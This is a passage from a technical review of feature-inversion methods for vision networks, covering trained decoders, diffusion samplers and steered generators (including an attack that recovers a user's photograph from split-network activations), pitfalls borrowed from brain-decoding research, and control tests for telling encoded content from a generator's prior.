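Mahendran and Vedaldi had inverted the same layers and obtained sharper pictures. But Dosovitskiy and Brox point out that those earlier reconstructions completely lost the colours and positions in the higher layers. Someone who saw only those pictures might conclude that fc6 discards colour, while the decoder's pictures would lead them to conclude that it keeps it.

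In their 2016 paper, Dosovitskiy and Brox measured the error of the optimised images in pixels and in the activations the images produce when fed back through AlexNet. Both errors are on the same percentage scale as before.

| Layer | Optimisation: pixel error | Optimisation: activation error | Squared-error decoder: pixel error |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 71% | 19% | 35% |
| fc6 | 80% | 19% | 51% |
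| fc7 | 82% | 16% | 56% |
| fc8 | 84% | 9% | 58% |

For fc6, they also trained a newer squared-error decoder, which had a pixel error of 46% but an activation error of 79%. In AlexNet's activations, the decoder's blurry average differed from the photograph almost as much as another photograph would. Each method did well on the quantity it minimised and badly on the other.

Dosovitskiy and Brox explain this by distinguishing two kinds of inverse of the layer Φ. Optimisation searches for an image R(z) whose activations match the given activations z, so that Φ(R(z)) ≈ z. Training a decoder searches for a function L that recovers the original photograph x from its activations, so that L(Φ(x)) ≈ x. If only one image could produce each set of activations, the two inverses would agree. They differ for the two-pixel camera whose second pixel is always 2, where optimisation gives (5, 5), a correct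 pre-image, but the decoder gives the original photograph, (8, 2).

The wrongly coloured reconstructions therefore show that some image with the wrong colours produces nearly the same activations in AlexNet as the photograph. That image may be one that no camera would take, so the result doesn't show that the layer lacks information about the colours of photographs. If the decoder can recover the colours of new photographs, and its prior alone could not have supplied them, then the layer does encode those colours.

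The optimised images still had activation errors of 9% to 19%, and the missing colour might account for part of that. One could test this by changing the hue of the original photograph and measuring how much its activations change. If they change by much less than the remaining error, correcting the colour during optimisation would have done little to reduce that error, but a decoder could still have learned to infer colour from the small difference.

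### Did the colour come from the prior?

Correct colours in a reconstruction don't show that the layer encodes colour if the decoder could have produced them without colour information from that layer. Dosovitskiy and Brox, for example, got green grass and blue sky from greyscale descriptors. People in those reconstructions sometimes came out partly grey because training with squared error pushes the decoder towards the average of the possible colours. Clothes of a given texture come in many colours, and their average is close to grey.

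The decoders for HOG, SIFT and a third descriptor, LBP, typically produced similar colours, even though some were wrong. All three were trained on ImageNet photographs, so the similarity does not independently confirm the colours.

HOG normalises away absolute brightness, yet the decoder reconstructed dark regions as dark. The small constant added during normalisation might have let a trace of brightness survive, but multiplying the input image by 10 or by 0.1 hardly changed the reconstruction, so the decoder was not using such a trace. It was inferring brightness from the pattern of edges and from what the image seemed to show.

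Dosovitskiy and Brox ran the corresponding check on AlexNet with a photograph of a red apple. They changed the hue to make green and blue versions, then decoded the fc8 scores of all three. The reconstructions had the right colours. The decoder's prior is the same for each version, so the differences between the reconstructions must come from the activations. Changing the hue also affected AlexNet's classification, so in this case the network used the colour information as well as retaining it.

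They then tested which of the 1,000 scores carried the colour. Setting the five largest to zero made little difference to the reconstruction, whereas keeping only those five made it much worse. Most of the recoverable detail was in the scores of classes to which AlexNet gave almost no probability. AlexNet would not normally produce either altered vector, and the decoder had not been trained on such vectors. The unfamiliar input may have contributed to the poor result from the top five alone, so that result is weaker evidence than the good result without them.

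Allakhverdov and colleagues built on the idea of a controlled colour change using SigLIP2, an encoder trained on images and text. They ran 1,024 photographs through it, along with copies in which red and blue were swapped. They then used these pairs to fit a single rotation that turns the activation vector of each original patch into that of the recoloured patch. When they applied the rotation to the activations of new photographs and decoded the results, the reconstructions had red and blue swapped and looked almost identical to reconstructions from the recoloured photographs.

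Their decoder was trained with squared error on ordinary photographs only, so its prior does not favour the swapped colours. This is good evidence that the patch activations contain colour in a simple form. They also fitted a linear map from the activations of grey images to those of the colour versions, which worked well for skin, grass and sky, whose colours are predictable. Here the guessed colours come from the fitted map, and the decoder only displays them.

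### What perceptual and adversarial losses add

To remove the blur, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016) added two losses to the squared pixel error. The first, a perceptual loss, measures the distance between the activations that the reconstruction and the photograph produce in a fixed network, usually AlexNet up to conv5. This loss is much lower for fur with every hair slightly out of place than for a smooth brown patch. The second, an adversarial loss, uses a discriminator, a network trained alongside the decoder to tell reconstructions from real photographs. It penalises the decoder whenever the discriminator succeeds.

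They tested the losses by leaving some out. With only the pixel and adversarial losses, the reconstructions from fc6 were sharp but showed objects that did not correspond to those in the photographs, because both losses are low for any natural-looking picture that roughly matches the blurry average. Without the adversarial loss, the results were very noisy, because many unnatural images produce the right activations.

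With all the losses together, reconstructions from conv5 were nearly perfect, and those of some simple objects and landscapes from fc8 were almost as good. At fc6, the activation error fell from 79% to 48%, and the reconstructions looked better even though their average pixel error rose from 46% to 55%.

That trade is sensible for making pictures, but it makes them harder to use as evidence. In a squared-error reconstruction, blur at least indicates where the decoder could not determine a value. An adversarial loss penalises blur, so the decoder fills those places with plausible detail, which cannot be told apart in the picture from detail that the activations determined. For one of the printed examples, the decoder generated dogs from fc7 and fc8. The face in a sharp reconstruction could be invented in the same way.

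The choice of network for the perceptual loss can also change the content of the reconstruction. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained an autoencoder using a loss network that had learned to ignore colour changes, and the output did not preserve the exact colours. In feature inversion, an experimenter could easily attribute the same error to the layer being inverted. A useful precaution is to compare the result with that of a decoder trained on the same activations with plain squared error. Content that appears in both reconstructions is less likely to be an effect of the loss network, though it may still come from the training photographs.

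### Inverting the class scores

Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, applied a stronger adversarial decoder to the class scores (logits). They built it from BigGAN, an image generator, and gave it the logits and a random noise vector. The discriminator tested both whether a picture looked real and whether it fitted the logits. They used no separate pixel loss, and the pictures were only 64 by 64 pixels.

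The reconstructions mostly got colour, texture and background right, but often got the exact positions and number of objects wrong, as well as the left-right orientation. When Teterwak and colleagues kept the scores fixed and changed the noise, a dog's body could move from one side of its face to the other. The pictures flipped horizontally but not vertically. Teterwak and colleagues attribute the loss of left-right orientation to the classifiers' training, which included mirrored copies of the photographs.

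They interpret the differences between such pictures as information that the classifier has discarded. This is plausible for mirroring, but the inference requires the pictures to produce the same scores, and many don't. The standard ResNet-152 assigned the same class to only 49.3% of the reconstructions of photographs it had classified correctly. For an adversarially trained ResNet-152, the figure was 54%. Each pair of pictures therefore needs to be checked for matching scores before the difference between them is treated as an invariance.

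In a small comparison with four people and 64 images, participants judged the reconstruction from the adversarially trained network closer to the original 76.5% of the time. Engstrom and colleagues had found the same advantage when reconstructing images by optimisation, but it might have come from gradients that made the optimisation easier. The decoder doesn't use the classifier's gradients, so Teterwak and colleagues conclude that adversarially trained scores contain more information about the individual image. This type of decoder can certainly recover more from them. However, the standard network's scores may hold similar detail in smaller differences, because adding equal noise to both sets of scores changed the content of the standard network's reconstructions much more.

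The same people preferred the new decoder to Dosovitskiy and Brox's in 87.5% of comparisons, but the older decoder scored slightly better on LPIPS, an automatic measure of perceptual distance. The older decoder was trained on a loss very similar to LPIPS, so its score partly reflects how well it met its training objective.

One of their experiments shows that the overall level of the adversarially trained network's scores carries some information about brightness that cannot affect the predicted probabilities. A classifier turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, and adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Yet adding such a constant changed the contrast and sharpness of the reconstruction, and brightening the input photograph shifted the scores in a corresponding way.

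### Decoding a grid of patches or a single vector

Since 2025, decoders of this kind have become components of image generators. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) froze existing image encoders and trained a decoder for each with pixel, perceptual and adversarial losses, calling each pair a representation autoencoder. Their main encoder was DINOv2, which learned from images without labels and is widely believed to keep meaning at the expense of detail. Reconstructions from its features had an rFID of 0.49 (lower is better), compared with 0.62 for SD-VAE, a widely used autoencoder built for reconstruction.

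The comparison is less surprising given the size of each representation. DINOv2 outputs 256 patch vectors of 768 numbers each, or 196,608 numbers in total, exactly as many as a 256 by 256 pixel colour image contains. SD-VAE compresses the same image to 4,096 numbers.

The rFID score also has a serious weakness as evidence about a layer, because it compares the overall statistics of the reconstructions with those of the originals and never compares a reconstruction with its own photograph. Matching every reconstruction to the wrong photograph would not change the score. PSNR does compare each pair, using a logarithmic measure of squared pixel error in which higher is better. The table gives both scores for several more recent decoders, with each PSNR also converted into an approximate error per pixel on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. The first three rows come from *Improved Baselines with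 Representation Autoencoders* (Singh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), and the last two from *Adapting Self-Supervised Representations as a Latent Space for Efficient Generation* (Gui, Schusterbauer and colleagues, 2025).

| Activations given to the decoder | PSNR | Error per pixel | rFID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch grid, last layer only | 18.93 | 29 | 0.60 |
| Patch grid, last 23 layers of DINOv3-L added together | 27.03 | 11 | 0.18 |
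| The same, with more training data for the decoder | 29.13 | 9 | 0.16 |
| One DINOv2 vector, after fine-tuning | 14.94 | 46 | 1.85 |
| One vector from RCG, a purely semantic code | 9.31 | 87 | 3.20 |

DINOv3-L is a larger successor to DINOv2. For the good result in the second row, Singh and colleagues added the activations of its shallow and deep layers into one grid, and the shallow ones supply much of the detail. Du, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Reconstruction–Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders*, estimated each layer's average contribution to PSNR and found that the five shallowest contributed most. The second-row result therefore doesn't show what the last layer encodes on its own, for which the relevant figure is 18.93.

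The second and third rows use the same encoder and activations, but training the decoder on more photographs raised PSNR by 2.1 in the third. Some of the blur in the second row therefore came from the decoder, so that row's error overstates how much detail is missing from the activations.

Du and colleagues also changed only the decoder, training it on averages of randomly chosen layers. PSNR rose from 27.04 to 27.52, while rFID worsened from 0.18 to 0.42, so the reconstructions became more faithful but less realistic as a set. Leaving out a single shallow layer had lowered PSNR by up to 3 points with the standard decoder, but lowered it by less than 0.5 with the new one. The larger drop was mostly due to the standard decoder's poor performance on unfamiliar input, so it would have been a poor estimate of the information found only in that layer.

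All these grids keep a separate vector for each patch, so the decoder's input preserves roughly where everything was. Singh and colleagues discard the class token, the extra vector that summarises the whole image. Gui and colleagues decoded only that vector, which has 768 numbers in their main experiments, using the type of generative decoder that the next section covers. Reconstruction from the frozen DINOv2 vector was poor. They then fine-tuned the token's starting value, leaving the rest of the encoder frozen, and reached the 14.94 in the table. That result comes from the altered encoder, so it doesn't show that the original vector contained the same detail.

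When the encoder started from random weights instead of pretrained ones, the same single-vector design reached a PSNR of 19.64, so the vector's size was not the limit. Its pictures did, however, score as less realistic on rFID. As with AlexNet and its autoencoders, what the encoder had learned to put into the vector mattered more than the vector's size.

A face recogniser usually stores one embedding per face, so the figures for patch grids are a poor guide to what someone could recover from its database. They are more relevant to a system that stores or transmits a whole grid of activations, because most of the picture may be recoverable from the grid even when the encoder is frozen and was trained for recognition.

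## Reconstructing an image with a generative model

A generative model returns a sharp image that differs from run to run, whereas a squared-error decoder returns a blurred average. Comparing runs can show which details the activations don't determine. But within a single image, the details added by the model look as convincing as those determined by the activations.

Most recent work uses diffusion models, which are networks trained to predict the random noise that has been added to photographs in varying amounts. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, so different starting noise leads to a different image. Researchers can train a diffusion model to take the activations as an extra input, or search the outputs of an existing one for an image whose activations match the original's.

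### Sampling images from the activations

Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, trained diffusion models to remove noise from ImageNet photographs, giving each model the vector of 2,048 activations that a ResNet-50 had computed for the clean photograph. They trained a separate model for each type of vector and used no class labels.

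An ideal sampler of this kind draws an image x with probability

p(x | z) = p(x) / p(z) if Φ(x) = z, and 0 otherwise

Here Φ(x) is the layer's activations for x, p(x) is how often x occurs among photographs, and p(z) is the total probability of all photographs that produce the activations z. The sampler returns only images that produce z, each in proportion to its prior probability p(x). For the two-pixel camera that takes (9, 1) three times as often as (1, 9), the sampler returns (9, 1) in about three of four runs and (1, 9) in the rest, never their average.

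### How to read many samples

Bordes and colleagues generate several samples from one vector and compare them. They treat what all the samples share as encoded in the vector, and what varies greatly as not retained. These two inferences are a good starting point, but both need qualification.

In the earlier example where the second pixel is always 2, every sample is (7, 2) if the layer outputs 9 and (3, 2) if it outputs 5. Both pixels are constant within each set of samples, but only the first changes with the activations. So when a property is constant across the samples for one photograph, the experimenter needs to look at samples for other photographs before concluding that the layer encodes it.

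The law of total variance expresses this for any property f that can be measured in a picture, such as the brightness of a pixel:

Var(f) = E[Var(f | Z)] + Var(E[f | Z])

The left side is the variation of f over all photographs. The first term on the right is the average variation among samples from the same activations, and the second measures how much the average of f changes with the activations. For the first pixel, the first term is zero but the second is not, so the activations fully determine its brightness. For the second pixel, all three quantities are zero because its brightness never varies. Similarly, a sampler trained only on front-facing portraits will produce front-facing portraits from any activations.

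A property that stays constant across samples can still be wrong. Bordes and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog very slightly so that a classifier would take it for a lion. Given the altered photograph's activations in a network trained with labels, the sampler produced lions. Its prior assigned almost no probability to the true source, a dog with a faint pattern of noise, because such images hardly ever occur among ordinary photographs. A property should count as encoded only if it stays constant within each set of samples, differs between photographs and agrees with the originals.

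A feature vector may still contain some information about a property that varies across the images sampled from it. Suppose half of all dogs in the training photographs face left, but the dog faces left in nine out of ten samples from one vector. The uncertainty about the direction has fallen from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so if the sampler is accurate, this vector provides about half a bit of information about the direction.

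A small set of samples can cause the opposite mistake, making a property that varies look constant. Bordes and colleagues show between three and nine samples per vector in their main comparisons. If an alternative appears in 10% of samples, a set of seven will miss it 48% of the time. It takes 29 samples to reduce that risk below 5%.

### What the samples showed about self-supervised networks

Bordes and colleagues mainly studied self-supervised networks, which learn from photographs without labels. Training encourages the network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same photograph, such as crops and greyscale versions. Many people had therefore assumed that the activations ignore these alterations, even though the training loss applies to the output of a small extra network, the projector. Users normally discard the projector after training and keep the main network, the backbone.

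Samples from the backbone's vectors kept even the pose and size of the animal, while samples from the projector's vectors varied much more. A linear probe's ImageNet classification accuracy was also about 10 percentage points lower on the projector's vectors.

Altering a photograph and generating new samples gives stronger evidence. When Bordes and colleagues enlarged the object, removed the colour or changed the background colour, samples from the backbone's vectors changed accordingly, but they didn't follow a vertical shift. Samples from the projectors generally followed the object's size but not the removal of colour or the change of background colour, although one method, Barlow Twins, showed little difference between backbone and projector. As with Dosovitskiy and Brox's recoloured apple, the activations must have carried the changes that the samples followed. Samples that don't follow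 a change are weaker evidence that the activations are invariant to it, since the sampler may fail to use a small difference.

Samples can also help diagnose a badly trained network. Bordes and colleagues trained one using crops but no colour changes. A linear probe on its vectors classified 95% of the training photographs correctly but only about 20% of the validation photographs. Samples generated from a guitar's vector had the guitar's colours but none of its shape, which suggests that the network had learned mostly colour and texture. The probe's validation accuracy was still well above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes, so the vectors carried some information about the object, perhaps through its colours.

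### When the sampler is at fault

In practice, a sampler can ignore part of the activations, which makes its samples vary too much. Running each sample back through the network can reveal this. Bordes and colleagues compared each sample's vector with those of 50,000 validation photographs and ranked the photographs by closeness. A rank of 1 means the source photograph was the closest.

The mean rank was 1.00 for two self-supervised networks, DINO and Barlow Twins, 1.16 for a third, SimCLR, and 5.65 for the network trained with labels. Bordes and colleagues explain that training with labels pushes photographs of the same class together, so a small error can change which one is nearest. That is plausible, but it weakens their finding that this network ignores backgrounds, because some of the variety in its samples may come from pictures that don't closely match the source's activations. Even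 a rank of 1 shows only that no other photograph in the set was closer, so the remaining distance should be reported too.

In another test, the sampler was clearly the cause of poor reconstructions. Bordes and colleagues used segmentation masks from Cityscapes, which are street scenes with each type of object painted in a flat colour. A sampler trained on ImageNet reconstructed them poorly from DINO's vectors. When they trained a new sampler on such masks and left DINO unchanged, the reconstructions almost matched the originals. Someone who saw only the first reconstructions could have concluded that DINO discards the layout of a mask.

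### Steering a ready-made generator

Training a sampler for every layer takes a lot of computation. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Visual Secrets*, instead steered an existing text-to-image model, similar to Stable Diffusion 2.1. They were studying split networks, in which a phone runs the first layers and sends the activations to a server that runs the rest. They asked whether someone with access to the server could recover the user's photograph.

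Their model is a latent diffusion model, meaning that it removes noise from a compressed version of the image, which a decoder then expands into pixels. Write D(v) for the image it generates from the starting noise v. The attack searches for the v that minimises

‖Φ(D(v)) − Φ₀‖² + λ V(D(v))

where Φ₀ stands for the stolen activations and V for total variation, as in Mahendran and Vedaldi's method. Each of the 1,500 steps generates an image in 20 denoising steps, runs it through the phone's layers and uses backpropagation to adjust v. Before each generation, the method rescales v to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, because the generator was trained to start from noise of that kind.

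The table gives average results for 100 ImageNet photographs and three layers of a ResNet-50, without a text prompt. The first number in each cell is the PSNR in decibels, and the second is SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images.

| What the search adjusts | Layer 12 | Layer 24 | Layer 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pixels | 28.9 / 0.85 | 15.3 / 0.62 | 8.0 / 0.09 |
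| The input to the decoder alone | 35.4 / 0.92 | 33.0 / 0.88 | 18.3 / 0.70 |
| The input to the whole diffusion model | 40.2 / 0.96 | 37.0 / 0.95 | 29.9 / 0.88 |

The stolen activations were the only information about the individual photograph in these runs, so layer 36 keeps far more of the image than the pixel search recovered. The size of the gain over the pixel search is less informative, because that search did so badly. Under the standard definition of PSNR, a uniform mid-grey picture always scores at least 6.0, only 2 points below the pixel search's score at layer 36. The formula printed in the paper also leaves out the squares, so it's safer not to compare these figures with PSNRs from other studies.

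Zhang and colleagues also inverted the final output of a CLIP image encoder. Their reconstructions had a PSNR of 13.2 and an SSIM of 0.50, compared with 5.8 and 0.11 for the pixel search. Onoo and colleagues often got flat coloured pictures from a larger CLIP model with a different prior. Zhang's better result makes it more likely that the search by Onoo and colleagues failed, although the two studies used different versions of CLIP.

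Steering minimises the mismatch directly, but it doesn't sample from p(x | z). Different starting points may lead to different images, and how often each appears depends partly on the optimiser, so counting them would not measure how uncertain a property remains once the activations are known.

### How much of the gain comes from the prompt?

For deeper layers, Zhang and colleagues added a text prompt. They chose 30 photographs with simple backgrounds, ten each of sky, grassland and snow, and gave the generator the prompt "blue sky", "a piece of grassland" or "snow". At layer 48 of the ResNet-50, the PSNR rose from 5.2 to 14.9 and the SSIM from 0.03 to 0.54. The gains for a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer were similar.

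These results are much weaker evidence about what the layer encodes, because the experimenter chose the prompt to suit the photograph. Like DeconvNet's switches, the prompt adds information about the image that bypasses the layer.

The unprompted score of 5.2 is lower than a uniform grey picture would get, so almost any picture with roughly the right background would be a large improvement. A PSNR of 14.9 means an error of about 46 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel, and a plain blue picture might score about as well on some photographs of sky.

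The prompt may also have helped legitimately, by starting the search near a good solution while the activations determined the rest. One could test this by keeping the prompt "blue sky" but supplying the activations of a different sky photograph. If the result matches the original photograph just as well, the prompt accounts for the gain. Zhang and colleagues show pictures generated from the prompts alone, but their main comparison does not score these pictures, so how much of the gain came from the prompt is unknown.

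They also trained a network to predict the generator's starting noise from the activations, for attackers who can query the phone's layers but not inspect them. With this version, adding a prompt raised the SSIM from 0.03 to 0.50 for layer 48 of the ResNet-50, but only from 0.46 to 0.56 for CLIP's final output. Prompts seem to help most when the reconstruction from activations alone is poor.

A poor prompt can also hinder reconstruction. The prompt "yellow pickup park along the road" did not improve the reconstruction of a photograph of a truck, possibly because the generator drew the truck with the wrong shape and position. Zhang and colleagues suggest trying every candidate prompt and keeping the best result. This is fair if the best result is the one with the smallest mismatch in activations, because an attacker can compute that. An attacker couldn't choose the result that looks most like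 the original without having the original to compare it with.

### RevFlow and the work left to the decoder

RevFlow, an image generator introduced in November 2026, gives some idea of how much a generative model has to supply at different depths. In *Generation as Reverse Encoding*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) start from the representation autoencoders described in the previous section, which generate deep activations and use a separately trained decoder to turn them into pixels. They argue that the decoder does more of the synthesis as the activations become more abstract. In one of their examples, such a decoder turned a grey Christmas hat red.

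RevFlow goes back through the encoder in stages. It first generates activations for layer 23 of DINOv3-L, the last layer, then uses those to generate activations for layer 7, which it decodes to pixels. In reconstruction tests, it kept the hat grey and its average PSNR was 30.25, but it was decoding the photograph's real layer-7 activations rather than ones it had generated. When Shi and colleagues trained a decoder of the same size on layer 23, the PSNR was 19.87. The typical error per pixel was about 26 brightness levels from layer 23, compared with 8 from layer 7.

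The grey hat is therefore evidence about layer 7. If RevFlow had generated the layer-7 activations from the photograph's layer-23 activations, they could not have contained more information about the photograph than layer 23 did. The red hat doesn't prove that the deep layer had lost the colour, because the decoder may have failed to use that information and produced the usual colour of Christmas hats instead. Changing the hat's hue in the photograph and decoding it again would help to distinguish these explanations, as Dosovitskiy and Brox's test with the apple did.

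Shi and colleagues also found that, over 50,000 photographs, a linear map from layer 23 explained 57.4% of the variance of layer 7's activations, whereas the class label explained 4.2%. The best nonlinear predictor would explain at least as much as the linear map, so at most 42.6% of the variance is left for a generative model to fill in. This figure is more useful than the quality of the final picture, which can be high even when the filled-in part is wrong.

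### The warning from brain decoding

The most thorough study of convincing but false reconstructions comes from neuroscience. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) examines methods that reconstruct what a person is looking at from a brain scan. Some of the problems it describes don't arise when the activations come directly from a network rather than a brain.

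These methods use a translator, usually a linear map, to predict an image network's features from the scan, and a generator to turn the predicted features into a picture. Two of the methods were text-guided. They predicted CLIP features of captions and passed them to a text-to-image diffusion model. The third, iCNN, searched for an image whose VGG19 features matched the predicted ones, with a pretrained generator as its prior.

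All three produced fairly good results on the Natural Scene Dataset, a large collection of scans. On another dataset, designed so that the test images were unlike the training images, the iCNN reconstructions remained faithful to what the person had seen, but the text-guided methods produced realistic pictures of the wrong things, even when the person had seen a simple geometric shape.

Shirakawa and colleagues used a recovery check to find out which part was failing. They computed the true features of each test image and gave the generator these instead of features decoded from brain activity. The text-guided methods returned images with a similar meaning but a different appearance, while iCNN returned close matches. So even a perfect translation of brain activity into features could not have made the text-guided methods reproduce what the person saw.

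Some methods, including some that reconstruct faces with diffusion models, map a layer's activations into the input space of a ready-made generator. The experimenter should first test the generator without this mapping by giving it the true input vector computed from the photograph. If the generator doesn't produce the right face from that vector, a wrong face from the full method is weak evidence about what the layer encodes. Methods that invert a network's activations directly have no such mapping to remove, because they already work from the true features.

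Shirakawa and colleagues also tried to reconstruct three test images from VGG19's features, one layer at a time. Searching over pixels recovered the images reasonably well up to about the 11th of the 19 layers. Using an untrained generating network as the prior extended this to the 13th layer, and using a generator trained on natural images extended it to the 15th. VGG19 was the same throughout, so the depth at which the image seemed to disappear depended on the prior.

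One of the text-guided studies had generated five pictures per test image and shown the one most similar to the original. Shirakawa and colleagues repeated this with data that contained no information about the image, which they made by shuffling the measurements at each point in the brain across the test images, separately for each point. After picking the best of five, they still found convincing examples.

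The dataset helps explain this, because its images fall into about 40 clusters, such as airplanes, giraffes and tennis, that appear in both training and testing. A linear translator's prediction is always a weighted sum of the feature vectors in its training set, so with few clusters it tends to produce one of the training subjects. If it picked among 40 equally common subjects at random, at least one of five attempts would show the right one about 12% of the time. A hundred test images would then yield about 12 successes that could be published as examples.

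This problem is worse for brains because brain data are scarce and noisy, while researchers can compute clean network activations for as many photographs as they like. But even for a network, a translator fitted to a narrow set of photographs would have the same limitation, and picking the best of several samples by comparing them with the original is just as misleading.

The problem with one popular score also carries over. In pairwise identification, the scorer checks whether a reconstruction is closer to its own original than to another test image. Suppose the method recovers only the category, of which there are k equally common ones, and always distinguishes between categories. It then scores

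1/(2k) + (1 − 1/k)

because it has to guess only when both images belong to the same category. With two categories the score is 75%, and with 40 it is 98.75%, even though the method can't tell any two giraffes apart.

Whatever signal a picture is reconstructed from, its realism is poor evidence that it is accurate. Suppose 10% of a method's pictures are accurate and all the accurate ones look realistic. If only 12% of its pictures look realistic, a realistic one has an 83% chance of being accurate. If a better generator makes every picture look realistic, that chance falls to 10%. Shirakawa and colleagues add that large generators have probably been trained on the public photographs used for testing. The same concern applies to steered inversion of networks.

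### Measuring how much the signal contributes

Comparing results from real and uninformative signals shows how much of a score the generator's prior could have achieved alone. In *Seeing Without Seeing*, a review of attempts to reconstruct imagined pictures from brain activity, Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026) propose combining such comparisons into one number, normalised neural dependence (Λ). If a picture has a high similarity score but Λ is near zero, its quality comes from the generator. They describe Λ as a diagnostic that nobody has yet validated on independent data.

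The review also describes a good way to run the comparison with human judges. In a test of MIRAGE, one of the reconstruction methods, people chose which of two pictures was closer to the target. The wrong option was decoded from random brain patterns, so both pictures benefited equally from the generator's realism.

The idea transfers easily to networks. For a similarity score with a maximum of 1, a simple measure of the same kind (not the review's own formula) is

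(S_true − S_null) / (1 − S_null)

where S_true is the average score with the photograph's own activations and S_null is the average with another photograph's activations, keeping the prompt and everything else the same. Take the SSIM of 0.54 that Zhang and colleagues obtained with prompts at layer 48. If other activations with the same prompts scored 0.50, the measure would be 0.08, and the prompts would account for nearly all of the result. If they scored 0.10, it would be 0.49.

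The choice of substitute determines what the measure tests. If the substitute activations come from a random photograph, the score includes the layer's information that the image contained a sky. Using another photograph of sky limits the score to details beyond that. The review's proposal also includes a comparison within the same category. For a face, the substitute should come from a different person of similar age and appearance, or the score may reflect those general traits.

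## Control tests on a reconstruction

A recognisable face in a reconstruction may come from the activations, but it may also come from the image prior, a leak such as a text prompt, or choosing the best of several pictures. The table lists five tests in the order to run them. The first three need only the inversion method already in place. The fourth needs new test images, and the fifth repeats the whole procedure, including any decoder training, on a second network.

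| Test | What it rules out | What a pass looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Invert the mean activations, then another image's | The prior or a leak supplied the content | The content disappears with the mean and becomes the other image's content after the swap |
| Shuffle the activations | Typical activation values and a lucky choice of picture were enough | The content disappears, even when the experimenter picks the best picture in the same way |
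| Run the reconstruction back through the network | The search failed, or the decoder's picture doesn't fit the activations | The mismatch is much smaller than the change that the disputed content makes |
| Plant known content in the test images | The method invents plausible content, or can't show this kind of content at all | Viewers identify the planted content far more often than chance |
| Invert an untrained copy of the network | The architecture alone explains the result | The trained network's reconstructions show content that the untrained copy's lack |

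### Uninformative activations

Averaging a layer's activations over many photographs gives typical values with nothing specific to the test image. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026), a study of how vision-language models read diagrams, uses such an average as its uninformative reference. If inverting the average also produces the disputed face, the face did not come from information specific to the test image.

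If a decoder produces a generic blur from the mean activations, it may have failed simply because the input was unfamiliar, since perhaps no photograph produces those activations. Using another photograph's activations avoids this problem. If person A's embedding gives A's face and person B's gives B's, with the same prompt and random seed, the difference must have come from the embeddings.

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, explain why this test matters so much. The weight of a convincing picture as evidence is the ratio

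Λ = P(convincing | accurate) / P(convincing | not accurate)

With a good method, nearly all accurate reconstructions usually convince viewers, so the strength of the evidence from a convincing picture depends on how often inaccurate ones do too. Running the method on uninformative activations is a way to measure this. If 90% of accurate reconstructions convince viewers but so do 45% of those from swapped activations, a convincing picture only doubles the odds that the reconstruction is accurate. If the 45% were 1%, a convincing picture would multiply those odds by 90.

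The bottom figure is easy to underestimate. *BrainBits* (2024), which measured how much reconstructions from brain scans depend on the brain signal, found that generators score far higher on random input than most people expect. Picking the best of several pictures raises the figure further, so the control has to include the same selection. The control also needs enough runs, because a true rate of about 3% can still produce no accidental successes in 100 runs. The normalised score from the previous section can then express the difference between the real and control results.

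### Shuffled activations

Shuffling each unit's values separately across the test images keeps every unit's usual range but breaks up the combinations. If one unit outputs 1, 2 and 3 for three photographs and another outputs 10, 20 and 30, the shuffled activations might be (2, 30), (3, 10) and (1, 20). A face that still appears in the reconstruction can't depend on the combination of activations that the photograph produced. Its disappearance would be weaker evidence that it does, because the shuffled combinations may be unlike any in the decoder's training data.

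The shuffle has to cover every input to the reconstruction. Shirakawa and colleagues first shuffled only the brain signal that produced a rough initial image, leaving the signal for the text features intact. The resulting pictures were plausible, but they could still have depended partly on real brain activity. The researchers ruled that out only when they shuffled both signals.

The experimenter can also shuffle the positions of the patches in one image's grid. If the eyes, nose and mouth still appear in their usual places in the reconstruction, the decoder is supplying the layout of the face, although its parts may come from the patches.

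### Running the reconstruction back through the network

The next test compares the reconstruction's activations with the target's. Feather and colleagues used two kinds of correlation and a signal-to-noise ratio. One reason to use several measures is that they detect different errors. If the reconstruction's activations are all twice as large as the target's, for example, the correlation is 1, but the error is as large as the signal. When Feather and colleagues reconstructed images from AlexNet's first rectified layer with their strongest smoothness prior, only 2 of 400 passed the test.

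The reconstructions had to be closer to their targets than random pairs of training images are to each other. This is a sensible minimum, but it is too lenient for a claim about identity, because two random photographs differ in almost everything. A better test compares the reconstruction's error with how far the embedding moves when only the disputed content changes. Suppose that removing a person's glasses moves the embedding by 0.1, while the reconstruction's embedding is 0.3 away from its target. The reconstruction then can't tell us whether the embedding records the glasses, even if glasses appear in it.

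An image that looks like noise can pass this test, as the model metamers did, and a failure doesn't show that the layer has lost information. For example, the squared-error decoder for AlexNet's fc6 fails, although it recovered colours that optimisation had missed. When a method uses a ready-made generator, the recovery check from the previous section helps find the cause of a failure.

### Planted content

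A prior can supply predictable details, such as the green of grass, but not which of 16 symbols an experimenter has printed at random on someone's shirt. If viewers can reliably identify the symbol from the reconstruction, the activations must have carried it. Viewers who were only guessing would be right once in 16 attempts on average, and would get at least 8 out of 20 right in fewer than one in 60,000 such tests.

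*Hide and Seek* (2026) uses a graded version of this idea to test attribution methods, which score how much each concept matters to a classifier. It plants a shortcut in 0% to 100% of the images, in steps of 10%, and checks whether each method's scores rise as the classifier relies more on the shortcut. The paper's own method had a correlation of 0.85 on one dataset and 0.82 on another. The equivalent for inversion is to vary the symbol's size or contrast and find when viewers can no longer read it.

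A test of whether a deeper layer keeps certain symbols should start by reconstructing the same symbols from an early layer. If they are unreadable there too, the method probably can't draw them, and their loss at the deeper layer doesn't show that the layer discarded them. Decoders also need training photographs with randomly assigned symbols, or they may redraw an unfamiliar mark as a familiar object, such as a pocket. Even with these precautions, a probe may detect a symbol in the layer's activations that no viewer can see in the reconstruction.

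### Inverting an untrained copy

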